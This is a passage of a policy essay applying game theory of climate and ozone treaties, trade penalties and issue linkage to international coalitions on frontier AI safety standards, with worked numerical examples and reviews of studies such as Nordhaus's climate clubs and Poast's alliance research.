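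*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) explains why repetition may fail to prevent cheating when there are three or more players. Players who expect to meet again can punish anyone who cheats, but the standard result that this sustains cooperation assumes they cannot renegotiate. In practice, once a country has cheated, the others may do better by forgiving it and resuming cooperation than by punishing it, and a country that expects this has little to fear from cheating.

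Barrett also found that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains. The eight-player game has this property too. In the table, the cost of adopting varies while the benefit to each player stays at 4.

| Cost of adopting | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain it achieves | Total gain if all eight adopted | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 54 | 216 | 25% |
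| 10 | 3 | 66 | 176 | 38% |
| 18 | 5 | 70 | 112 | 63% |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Everyone joins only when there is almost nothing to gain. Research that makes safety measures cheaper can therefore shrink the coalition. Cutting the cost from 10 to 5 reduces it from three members to two, because two are now enough. Every player adopts the measures only when the cost falls below 4, and then no coalition is needed.

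Real states and companies differ, which may help larger coalitions hold together. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations applied to Debris Mitigation* (2010), a study of space debris, reports that identical countries form coalitions of three at most, but that larger and more useful ones may be possible when costs and benefits differ. However, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes a 2013 model in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. The Call for Control, most of whose signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, may be similar.

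A coalition can also grow by requiring less of its members. Barrett describes a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Free-riding persists in a shallow treaty even if every country joins, because each member then provides too little. The broad AI declarations that commit their signatories to almost nothing fit this description.

### When a penalty is believable

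A penalty on outsiders can keep a treaty both broad and deep. Holding out is worth 6 more than adopting, however many others have adopted, so any penalty above 6 would bring every player in. In general, the penalty has to exceed *c* − *b*, the part of the cost that the adopter does not get back.

Barrett argues that punishing a country usually hurts the countries that do it, so the size of a believable penalty limits how much a treaty can demand. If members of the eight-player coalition would carry out penalties of at most 4, the full standard would still attract only three players, who would produce a total gain of at most 66. A lighter standard, which costs each adopter 5 and brings every player 2, needs a penalty of just over 3. Because the members can enforce that, all eight would adopt the lighter standard and gain 11 each, or 88 in total.

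Threats of trade penalties are more believable when members have another reason to impose them. If some countries restrict a harmful product, its manufacture may move to countries that do not, a problem called leakage. Leakage undermines restrictions by countries that act alone, but it also gives treaty members a reason to stop buying from outsiders. Barrett thinks this is the main reason countries believed the trade threats in the Montreal Protocol. The same may be true of AI, since a government whose developers wait for safety tests would be under pressure from them to keep untested foreign models off its market.

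Even a believable penalty may need a large group behind it. In *Boon or Bane?*, Hagen and Schneider (2017) cite a 1997 model by Barrett in which a trade ban combined with a minimum number of participants could sustain full cooperation. The minimum means the first countries to sign do not have to cut off most of their trade while they wait for others. In a model with two groups of countries, Eichner and Pethig (2015) found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how the groups differed. In some cases the embargo would have held a global agreement together if countries had believed the threat, and payments between members could sometimes make the threat believable.

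### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how large a penalty would have to be. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club. Members put a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He ran the model with four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and with tariffs from zero to 10 percent, looking for coalitions that no region or group of regions would want to change.

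| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

Without a tariff, no country in Nordhaus's model joins the coalition at any carbon price. He also ran the model starting with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no such tariff. That coalition collapsed in every simulation.

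A small tariff is enough to get countries to join at a carbon price of $25 a ton, but even a large one achieves little at $100. A large country that would choose a price of $2.50 by itself has to raise it to $25 in the first case. In the second, it has to go from $10 to $100, which costs far more because each further cut in emissions is more expensive than the last. A given tariff does the same harm in both cases, so more countries accept it and stay out when the carbon price is higher. An AI coalition would have the same difficulty if it kept tightening its standard without raising the penalty for staying out.

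In Nordhaus's example, the carbon price is $25 and every high-income country except the United States has joined. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. The tariff therefore makes joining worth $52.3 billion more, but only $15.6 billion of this comes from escaping the members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders.

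A large country can gain from such a tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. This makes the penalty believable, since the members profit from imposing it. But the profit shrinks as more countries join, because there are fewer outsiders to charge. It also depends on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs. Nordhaus assumes the club's treaty would change trade law to forbid such retaliation.

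He presents the results as an extended example and warns that such a club could endanger the open trading system. The best club Bourany (2024) found, using a different model, is much harsher. It has a carbon price of $110 and a tariff of 50 percent, and it still leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran.

### When outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider dropped the assumption that outsiders would not retaliate. In the algebraic part of their study, retaliation makes trade penalties harmful to small coalitions and helpful to large ones, with the dividing line at (*N* + 1)/2 members, where *N* is the number of countries. A member of a small coalition faces tariffs from most of the world and can impose them on most of the world, but the harm from the tariffs it faces outweighs the benefit from those it imposes. A country that leaves a large coalition faces tariffs from all the remaining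 members.

With eight players, the dividing line is 4.5, so trade penalties help a coalition only if it has at least five members. In the trade example for the club of states, a player also gained more trade than it lost only if it joined at least four others.

Retaliation strongly affects who is willing to go first. In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, with a 2 percent tariff, because it could tax every other country's exports without retaliation. Hagen and Schneider's more detailed trade model uses a similar tariff but includes retaliation, and in it the United States would lose about $10 billion by going first and China about $30 billion. Having no coalition then becomes stable, because no country wants to start one alone.

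In the published version of their study, Hagen and Schneider (2021) add that the world can end up worse off even if penalties enlarge the coalition, because the lost trade may outweigh the environmental gain. They write in their summary that a club using trade sanctions needs both Europe and the United States. Their 2017 draft also cites a study of whether other countries could force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, which found that even a trade war was not a credible threat because the United States has too much power in world markets. Middle powers that hope to draw Washington into an AI agreement through trade penalties would probably face the same obstacle.

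Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic, although outsiders can retaliate in their model too. In their model, the founders move first, choose the most effective penalties against outsiders, and set the highest carbon price at which every other country still joins. If the European Union and the United States found the club, this price is $53 a ton and global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent. They estimate that the three together achieve 68 percent of the best possible reduction, compared with 33 percent for the European Union alone.

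These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies start from different points. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that the founders have already committed, and each of their founding groups includes at least one of the world's largest markets. Hagen and Schneider ask whether countries would commit at all. Both studies suggest that a club enforced by trade depends more on the size of its founders' markets than on the number of founders.

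### What the Montreal Protocol adds

Osmani and Tol point out that the basic theory cannot account for a treaty with as many members as the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Developing countries were slow to join at first, but by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The treaty bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Its members also threatened to restrict goods made with these chemicals, but Barrett notes that they never had to. This may be because the threat persuaded countries to join, but they may also have joined for other reasons. The clearest evidence that the threat mattered is the case of Russia, which warned in the 1990s that it would not meet its obligations. The other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett writes that this worked.

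Trade penalties alone would have treated some countries unfairly. A poor country may gain little from protecting the ozone layer, and Barrett distinguishes such a country from a free-rider, which wants the benefit but leaves the cost to others. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund through which rich countries would cover poorer members' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered to them, although the trade restrictions were also taking effect then.

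Nordhaus excludes such payments from his club because any division of the gains can be undone by a better offer to some members. If three regions share 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Barrett agrees that payments do little to enforce an agreement. In his view, the fund replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own use of the chemicals with the problem of getting them to keep paying for cuts elsewhere.

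A simpler explanation for the treaty's success is that replacing the chemicals was cheap. In the game, a player whose cost is below 4 adopts without any threat or payment. The United States had banned most aerosols that used the chemicals in 1978, nine years before the treaty, so it evidently thought acting alone was worthwhile for some uses. But cheap substitutes do not explain why Russia needed a threat or why poorer countries wanted help with the cost. The treaty may also have made the substitutes cheaper, since chemical companies could expect a market for them once countries agreed to phase out the old chemicals.

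Most likely, low costs got the rich countries started, and the fund and the trade restrictions brought in most of the others. Costs are harder to keep low in frontier AI. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may have nothing equivalent to sell in the meantime.

### What a race changes

A country that stays out of an ozone treaty still benefits from a healthier ozone layer, and perhaps from some extra sales of the banned chemicals. A developer that keeps building AI while its rivals wait may take their customers, their staff and the technical lead, and it can take more when more rivals are waiting.

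Suppose that in the original game a player that holds out also gains 2 for every player that adopts and, for simplicity, that adopters lose nothing more than before. The gain from holding out is then 6 plus 2 for every other player that has adopted, which comes to 12 when three others have adopted and 20 when all seven others have. A fixed penalty of 7, which was enough to bring everyone in before, would no longer be enough to make a player adopt if even one other player already had.

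A penalty that grows with the club can still work, but the club must be larger. In the earlier trade example, membership became worthwhile once five others had joined. In the race, a player that joins six others gains trade worth 15 on balance but gives up 18 by adopting. The trade outweighs the loss only when all seven others have joined, because the player then gains 21 and gives up 20. The founders would therefore have to include all but one player.

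*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so taking care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

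In the simplest version, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If ability ranges from 0 to μ and there are *n* teams, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose μ is 2 and losing is as bad as a disaster, so that *e* is 1. Two teams would then take every precaution, four would choose a safety level of 0.5, and eight would choose 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. In the original game, by contrast, adding a player that never adopted would not change the other players' payoffs or choices.

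A coalition could also make the race less dangerous by sharing the winner's gains. If the eight teams agreed that the losers would receive three quarters of what the winner gets, *e* would fall to 0.25 and all of them would again take every precaution. O'Keefe's plan to share the benefits of AI, and to a lesser extent Amodei's, could therefore make participants more careful as well as more willing to join. But a team outside the agreement would still be racing for the whole prize.

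Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's abilities. A team that can see a close rival has a stronger reason to take risks. This complicates proposals to place evaluators inside each developer. Rivals would find it useful to learn that a developer was keeping its safety promises, but learning how close it was to a breakthrough could make them hurry.

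### When one careless developer is enough

In the original game, each adoption adds the same amount of safety. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks or fraud, where each careful developer removes some of the harm. It is less reasonable for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause. Suppose, at the other extreme, that each player gets the full 32 if all eight adopt and nothing if even one does not. The table shows the eighth player's choice when the other seven have adopted, with and without the race.

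| How safety works | Payoff from joining | Payoff from holding out | Holding out in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adoption adds safety | 22 | 28 | 42 |
| One holdout undoes all of it | 22 | 0 | 14 |

If one holdout can undo everyone else's efforts, the last player wants to join, even in this race. The coalition of all eight then holds together without any penalty. But any smaller coalition protects nobody, and its members would each give up 10 for nothing, whether there were three of them or seven.

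Such a coalition also depends heavily on trust. Without the race, a player does better by adopting only if it thinks there is more than about a 31 percent chance that all seven others will adopt. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 85 percent sure of each one. Verification is therefore much more valuable than in the original game, because players who are sure of each other would all adopt.

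Nordhaus briefly considers a similar case, in which damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass a threshold. He suggests that several combinations of countries could keep the world below it, and that an agreement might survive one country's temptation to leave but not several countries joining and leaving at once. His model leaves out such thresholds, so its encouraging results about small tariffs do not apply to cases that have them.

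The result for eight players also assumes that they all fear the catastrophe equally. Suppose one player values complete safety at only 8. Joining would cost it 10, so it refuses, and the other seven lose everything. They could pay it a little more than 2 to join, which is far less than the 22 each of them stands to gain. But a player that can wreck the agreement may demand far more than 2. If it could also gain 14 by racing ahead of the others, the payment for joining or penalty for refusing would have to exceed 16, even if it did not bargain hard.

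## How linking issues can make agreement possible

Voters may object to paying a foreign government to adopt a safety standard, especially if that government is a rival. A concession on another issue can replace the payment. It can also give governments more to lose by cheating and give a reluctant government new allies at home.

### Trading a standard for chips

Suppose country A wants country B to adopt a safety standard, and B wants to buy A's advanced chips. A would gain 6 from the standard, because an accident in B could spread across the border, but B would lose 4 by adopting it. B would gain 7 from the chips, but A would lose 3 in military advantage by selling them.

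| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | +6 | −4 |
| Chip access | −3 | +7 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

B will refuse the standard and A will refuse to sell the chips if the two issues are negotiated separately. If the standard and the chip sale can only take effect together, each country gains 3.

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the economics of exchange to bargains like this. Two countries can trade concessions because they value them differently, just as two people can trade goods. But Tollison and Willett thought that in most well-known attempts at linkage, countries that were dominant on one issue were trying to use that power to get their way on others.

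Whether B sees the chips as an offer or a threat depends on whether it already buys them. Suppose it does, and A threatens to cut off the supply unless B adopts the standard. B would lose 7 by refusing and 4 by adopting, so it gives in if it believes the threat. It ends up with the chips and the standard, as in the table, but 4 worse off than before the talks instead of 3 better off. It will probably start looking for another supplier.

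Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that when there is no agreement both sides prefer to conflict, linking issues can also sometimes create one.

Cash would work just as well in the example. A could pay B 5 for the standard and B could pay A 5 for the chips, and each would again gain 3. Concessions are less flexible than cash because they are hard to divide. If selling the chips cost A 7 instead of 3, the package would leave B 3 better off and A 1 worse off. The two countries would still gain 2 together, but A would refuse unless B could offer something else.

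Adding that third concession could rescue the deal, but the wrong one could ruin it. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how adding or removing issues or parties can create an agreement that everyone prefers to no deal, or destroy one. Suppose A, having reached the package in the table, also demands that B stop subsidising its own chipmakers, which is worth 2 to A and −4 to B. The package is now worth 5 to A and −1 to B, so B rejects it.

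A new party can help in a similar way. If B wants chipmaking machines that only country C produces, A has nothing to trade with B directly. But A could invite C to the talks and offer it a concession that C values at more than the 3 it loses by selling the machines. All three countries gain as long as A loses less than 6 from the concession. However, C can now block the agreement too.

### Making one agreement protect another

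A package that both countries like can still fail after they sign it. B could accept a year's supply of chips and quietly stop testing its models. Since no court can force B to resume, the agreement lasts only if B would lose more from A's response than it saves by cheating.

Research on how companies collude suggests one way to increase that loss. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when meeting the same rivals in several markets helps companies keep prices high. A company that undercuts its rivals in one market may face a price war in all of them. Governments that deal with each other on several issues are in a similar position.

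Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating on a safety standard, but would then lose 6 in every later year because its partners would abandon the standard too. It also has a trade agreement with the same partners. It would gain 2 by cheating on that agreement, but would then lose 8 in every later year. The government values each year half as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.5). The future losses on the standard are therefore worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. The future losses on trade are worth 8.

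If the agreements are separate, the government keeps the trade agreement and cheats on the standard, because cheating on the standard gains it 10 and loses it 6. If its partners would end both agreements when it cheated on either, a government that decided to cheat would cheat on both, since the punishment would be the same. It would gain 12 and lose 14, so it does better to keep both agreements.

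This works because the trade agreement has 6 to spare, which more than covers the standard's shortfall of 4. Neubauer (1999) explains in *Multimarket contact* that pooling makes no difference when the companies and the markets are the same. Linking the standard to an equally weak agreement would double the shortfall. A safety standard that is hard to enforce therefore needs to be linked to an agreement that both sides strongly want to keep. The temporary trade truce between the United States and China may not have much to spare.

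The discount factor also matters a great deal. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. A government will care less about losing an agreement if it expects its successor to withdraw, or if it thinks a lead in AI could soon settle its rivalry with the other side. The table compares the gain from cheating with the value of the later losses.

| Discount factor | Standard alone | Trade agreement alone | Both linked |
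|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fails (10 against 4) | Holds (2 against 5.3) | Fails (12 against 9.3) |
| 0.5 | Fails (10 against 6) | Holds (2 against 8) | Holds (12 against 14) |
| 0.65 | Holds (10 against 11.1) | Holds (2 against 14.9) | Holds (12 against 26) |

Linkage helps only in a middle range, from about 0.46 to 0.63. Above that range, the standard holds without linkage. Just below it, linkage does harm because the government cheats on both agreements, whereas it would have kept the trade agreement if the two had been separate.

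The exchange of chips for a standard has a similar problem. Suppose A and B repeat the exchange every year, again with a discount factor of 0.5. If B takes the chips and ignores the standard, it saves 4 at once but gives up a gain of 3 in every later year. Those later gains are worth only 3 today, so B would cheat. The two countries could solve this by linking the exchange to the trade agreement or by dividing it into smaller steps. If A shipped the chips every six months and could check B's compliance as often, B would save only 2 by cheating and lose future gains worth about 3.6 today.

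The World Trade Organization already allows some punishment across issues. A government can lose trade concessions if it fails to protect foreign patents and copyrights, and the reverse is also possible. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) mentions that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for the Union's banana policy. Ecuador is so small that it could have done little harm to the Union by taxing the Union's exports.

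### When linkage strengthens both agreements

In the worked example, the trade agreement has more than enough enforcement power, and the standard relies on the surplus. Limão considers a harder case, in which neither agreement has a surplus and governments can choose how far to cooperate on each. His model has two similar countries that set tariffs on imports and taxes on polluting production.

If the two policies are unrelated, as with car tariffs and whaling rules, linking them only moves enforcement from one to the other. Governments might get stricter environmental rules but also higher tariffs. In the published 2005 version of the study, Limão specifies that linking weakens the policy that was easier to enforce by itself. Attaching a safety standard to a trade agreement could likewise produce a stricter standard and less open trade. The exchange might be worthwhile overall, but exporters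 would have good reason to oppose it.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. Limão cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason in which players who met in two markets cooperated more in one and less in the other than players who met in each market separately.

Linkage can strengthen both agreements if the policies are strategic complements, which here means that a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile. A government that cheats raises its tariff and cuts its pollution tax. Each of these moves makes the other less worthwhile, so the government gains less from cheating on both agreements at once than the sum of the two separate gains. If cheating on both agreements in the earlier example gained the government 9 instead of 12, it would have 5 to spare instead of 2. Its partners could then ask for more on both issues.

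In Limão's model, tariffs and pollution taxes are complements only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care about it a lot, and the companies that compete with imports don't have too much political influence. Limão thinks poor countries often fail to meet the second condition, since they may give pollution less weight than other problems.

An AI catastrophe would certainly cross borders, but the other two conditions are more doubtful. The American government has publicly worried more about excessive regulation than about the harm that shared standards would prevent, and large AI developers have plenty of political influence. Limão's results come from a model of pollution and tariffs, so they are only a rough guide to AI, but they are a reason not to assume that a bigger package will strengthen every agreement in it.

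### Finding allies at home

So far we have treated each government as a single player with a single payoff. In practice, a standard that would benefit a country can fail because the companies that would pay for it are better organised than the people it would protect. Linking the standard to other issues can change this by giving other powerful groups a reason to support it.

*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) tests this idea on American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade. Farm trade is a demanding test because farmers have a lot of political power and fiercely resist foreign competition. An earlier version of the study, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), analyses 267 cases from 1970 to 1999, each covering one commodity or group of commodities in one negotiation.

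Davis scored each case from 0 to 3 for how firmly the negotiation tied farm goods to other sectors. Talks about farm goods alone scored 0, and talks that loosely linked several sectors scored 1. The Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s scored 2, because countries could pick and choose among the ten agreements it produced. The Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 scored 3, because countries had to accept or reject the whole package. She estimated how the score affected the chance of no, minor or major liberalisation, holding constant other influences such as American threats, economic growth and government budgets.

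For Japan, moving from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points, give or take 11. A ruling that Japan had broken international trade rules raised it nearly as much, by 66 points, and the most severe threats raised it by 38. Linkage also made liberalisation more likely in Europe, where such rulings had no significant effect.

The Uruguay Round shows how this happened. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body, Arthur Dunkel, proposed a single text covering every sector. Japan's export association immediately endorsed all of it and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. When it ratified the farm agreement, the government also gave farmers a side payment by approving $6 billion for rural areas. In 1998, by contrast, Asian and Pacific countries held talks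 in which each could set its own pace in each sector. Japanese business groups said little about fish, and the government refused to make any concessions on it.

Much of the 70-point estimate probably comes from one negotiation, the Uruguay Round. Cases from that round received the highest linkage score, as did legal complaints that combined farm and industrial goods. Davis counted each commodity in the round separately, but something else about the round, such as its length, may explain part of the result.

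Frontier developers, like farmers, are few and well organised. The plan to certify governments would give exporters of AI products a reason to lobby for a safety standard, and a package that let chipmakers sell more abroad would give them one too. But these companies would have to believe that they could not get access to foreign markets without the standard. Otherwise they would lobby for the access alone.

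Environmental groups have played a similar part in trade policy. Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, writes that the United States has long added other issues to trade negotiations to win more support at home for opening markets. Such support may not last if the groups behind it see that nobody is enforcing the clauses they were promised.

### How linkage can backfire

The group that gains from an added issue may be weaker than the group that loses. A government that offers chips in return for a safety standard may win over its chipmakers but anger its defence officials, who did not object to the standard itself. Limão shows that governments may refuse to link two issues even when they would gain overall, because those who would lose can vote against it. Larger negotiations also cost more to run. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage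 in International Negotiations*, point out that early work by Tollison and Willett and by Sebenius emphasised these costs.

An offer can also make the government proposing it look weak. The political scientist James Morrow made this argument in 1992 about crises in which each side is unsure whether the other would fight. A side that is confident in its threat has less need to offer something in return for what it demands, so its opponent may take a generous offer as evidence that the threat is empty.

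Suppose A demands that B adopt the standard and threatens a penalty that would make B lose 10. If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A will carry out the threat, it expects to lose 5 by refusing. It would lose only 4 by adopting, so it adopts without receiving anything in return. Now suppose A offers the chips to speed things up. If the offer leads B to lower its estimate to 30 percent, B expects to lose only 3 by refusing. It will no longer adopt the standard for nothing, and it may hold out for more chips. A could have gained 6 but will now gain 3 at most. This danger is probably smaller between governments that do not threaten each other, as in most alliance negotiations.

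A mistake can also make linked agreements fail together. Suppose inspectors wrongly conclude that a government has broken the safety standard. The government loses 6 a year if the agreements are separate and 14 if they are linked. Such mistakes seem more likely with AI than with tariffs, because anyone can read a tariff schedule but a safety test is open to interpretation. The partners could reduce the damage by suspending only part of the trade agreement. With a discount factor of 0.5, withdrawing just over half of its benefits would deter cheating on the standard.

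Critics of linkage in trade policy have long worried that it would cause more disputes. According to Limão, disputes over issues other than trade roughly tripled in the second half of the 1990s, mainly because of intellectual property. He thought it was too early to tell whether these disputes would reduce cooperation or fade as countries adjusted.

Threats can cause resentment that outlasts the negotiation. Davis argues that people tend to see a demand from one foreign government as bullying, while a ruling by an international panel makes the same demand look more legitimate. In Japan, the effect of threats depended on how secure the ruling party was. When the United States made a specific threat, the government had a 15 percent chance of agreeing to major liberalisation if its party held 40 percent of lower-house seats, but a 74 percent chance if it held 60 percent. The party's strength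 did not significantly change the effect of linkage or of a panel ruling.

Despite this resentment, threats still made liberalisation in Japan more likely overall, and Davis found no sign of a general backlash. But Europe kept its ban on American beef from cattle treated with hormones even after the United States imposed sanctions.

### Issues that belong together

Negotiators can link almost any two issues, but some links are easier to defend than others. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) examined how new knowledge changes what governments want and which issues they treat together. He distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator joins unrelated issues to gain leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the parties come to see the issues as parts of one problem.

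Chips and safety standards are connected because developers need large numbers of chips to train frontier models. A supplier that fears unsafe models has a reason to ask what a buyer will do with its chips, even if it wants nothing else from the buyer. If B abandoned the standard, A would want to stop selling B chips anyway, so A's threat to do so is believable. Similarly, the leakage of production to outsiders helped make the Montreal Protocol's trade threats believable.

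A link between the standard and beef imports would have no such advantage. If B abandoned the standard, A could ban B's beef, but this would raise prices for A's own shoppers without making any model safer. B might reasonably expect A to eventually lift the ban.

A substantive link works as Haas describes only if both sides accept that the issues are connected. China may see a safety condition on chips as another attempt to hold back its economy. That suspicion would not be unreasonable, since the United States already restricts the same chips because of their military uses. Joint research could help. If Chinese and American scientists agreed on which uses of computing power are most dangerous, their governments could limit the condition to those uses, which China would find easier to accept than a condition on every advanced chip it buys.

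## What alliance negotiations show about linkage

In the models of linkage, a trade concession can rescue talks about something else and give both sides more reason to keep their promises. Military alliances offer a good test because some governments have promised trade to the same states they promised to defend. Governments often negotiate alliances without discussing trade, so when the same talks cover both, the negotiators probably linked them deliberately.

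### What signed treaties leave out

The obvious test, counting how many alliance treaties contain trade provisions, misses the talks that broke down without a treaty. Suppose 100 sets of talks produced 50 treaties, and 10 of those treaties promise trade as well as defence. At least two very different histories could have led to those numbers.

| | Talks with a trade offer | Of these, successful | Talks without an offer | Of these, successful |
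|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers were rare | 12 | 10 (83%) | 88 | 40 (45%) |
| Offers were common | 40 | 10 (25%) | 60 | 40 (67%) |

Both rows contain the same 50 treaties, but talks with a trade offer succeeded nearly twice as often as the others in the first history and less than half as often in the second. Researchers can tell the two histories apart only if they have a record of the failed talks.

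Even with that record, simply comparing negotiations with and without linked offers can mislead, because governments choose when to make an offer. Linkage will look less useful than it is if they save concessions for talks that are going badly, and more useful than it is if they add trade once an alliance is nearly agreed.

Governments also choose whom to talk to. If they never open talks with unreliable states, reliability will seem to have no effect on whether talks succeed, even though it determined which talks took place. Similarly, a study of negotiations can estimate how a linked offer affects governments that are already negotiating, but not whether it would persuade a reluctant government to start.

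Economic diplomacy has the same gap. In *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, a study of investment treaties and trade agreements, Konken and Lee (2020) argue that failed negotiations are common and important. They point out that policymakers learn from their failures as well as their successes. One breakdown can therefore change what a government offers next time, so researchers cannot safely treat each negotiation as independent of earlier ones.

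### Alliance talks from 1860 to 1945

Databases of alliance treaties leave out negotiations that failed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast therefore combined an existing database of treaty provisions with his own data on failed European alliance negotiations.

Trade provisions in signed treaties are fairly easy to identify. In a 1946 defence pact, for example, Britain and Jordan each promised to treat the other's commerce no worse than that of its most favoured trading partner. Offers that negotiators made in failed talks are harder to identify because there is no final text.

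Poast counted each negotiation once, however many states took part. Researchers often split a group of states into pairs instead, which can produce odd results. For example, Belgium and Turkey are allies in NATO because each wanted an alliance that included the United States, which can't be seen by looking at those two countries alone.

He then used matching, which compares cases that are alike except for the factor under study. Suppose two neighbours of similar strength fear the same enemy, and one offers to cut its tariffs during their alliance talks. The best comparison is with two other neighbours in a similar position who talked only about defence. If a researcher finds a close match for each negotiation with a trade offer, the average difference in success between the two groups estimates how much the offers helped.

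Poast found that trade offers substantially increased the chance of agreement. In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he estimated the increase at 36 percentage points for the same period. If 45 out of 100 such negotiations would have succeeded without a trade offer, about 81 would have succeeded with one.

In earlier talks, between 1815 and 1859, negotiations with a trade offer were less likely to succeed, although there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Governments at that time probably saw less value in trade offers. If so, adding another issue to the talks helps only if the other side wants what is offered. For example, chips would do little for a government that has no data centres to put them in.

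### How much to trust the 36 points

Historians may know that talks took place but not everything that was offered. If they miss offers in failed talks, linkage will seem more effective than it was. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It starts with 20 talks that included a recorded trade offer, of which 16 succeeded, and 80 talks without one, of which 35 succeeded.

| Failed talks with an unrecorded offer | Success rate with an offer | Success rate without one | Difference in points |
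|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 44% | 36 |
| 5 | 64% | 47% | 17 |
| 10 | 53% | 50% | 3 |

Five missed offers would halve the estimate, and ten would nearly eliminate it. Poast tried to allow for this problem. Some other errors would make the estimate too low. If a trade offer helped win over a partner but was left out of the treaty, a researcher relying on the text would count that success as a case without linkage.

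Matching is also limited because it can only balance differences that the researcher has measured. Two governments that trust each other may be more willing both to discuss trade and to sign an alliance. If the researcher hasn't measured their trust, he or she will attribute its effect to the trade offer.

Research on international institutions suggests that such errors can be common. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies. They found that WTO membership had a significant effect on 34 percent of the outcomes they tested, even though these outcomes had little or nothing to do with trade rules in theory. Chance alone would produce a significant effect about 5 percent of the time at the usual threshold. Countries that join the WTO evidently differ from others in ways that standard methods fail to capture. Chaudoin,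 Hays and Hicks did not test Poast's work, but it relies on similar assumptions.

Trade and alliances may also have influenced each other. *Mars or Mercury redux* (2019) examines 271 bilateral trade agreements among 44 countries between 1871 and 1913, when both trade agreements and alliances multiplied. It treats alliances as a possible reason for signing a trade agreement, whereas Poast studied the reverse influence. A government may offer trade to win an ally, and may also find it easier to open its markets to a country that is already an ally.

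Poast's result is still better evidence than a collection of successful treaties, because he looked for cases that could have proved him wrong. His result makes it likely that trade offers helped some alliance talks succeed. The 36-point figure is much less certain, and his evidence doesn't justify applying it to other kinds of agreement.

### Whether allies kept linked promises

An offer could help negotiators reach an agreement that one side later ignores. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, therefore looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. These states are a hard test of an alliance promise because they are so likely to be invaded that other states hesitate to ally with them, and an ally may be tempted to abandon them when the invasion comes.

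Poast's dissertation compares buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions with buffer states in other alliances. Those with trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often, were attacked less often by third parties, and had allies who committed fewer opportunistic violations of the treaty. The last result bears most directly on linkage, since a country can escape invasion for many reasons unrelated to its allies. A 2007 study by the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun also found that states were less likely to violate alliances that covered other issues.

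These results have two possible explanations. The trade provisions may have given allies more to lose by breaking their word. Or the allies that agreed to them may already have valued the buffer state highly, perhaps because they traded with it a lot, and would have defended it anyway. In the second case, the provision helped the buffer state identify serious partners but did not make them more committed, so adding a similar provision to another treaty might not improve compliance.

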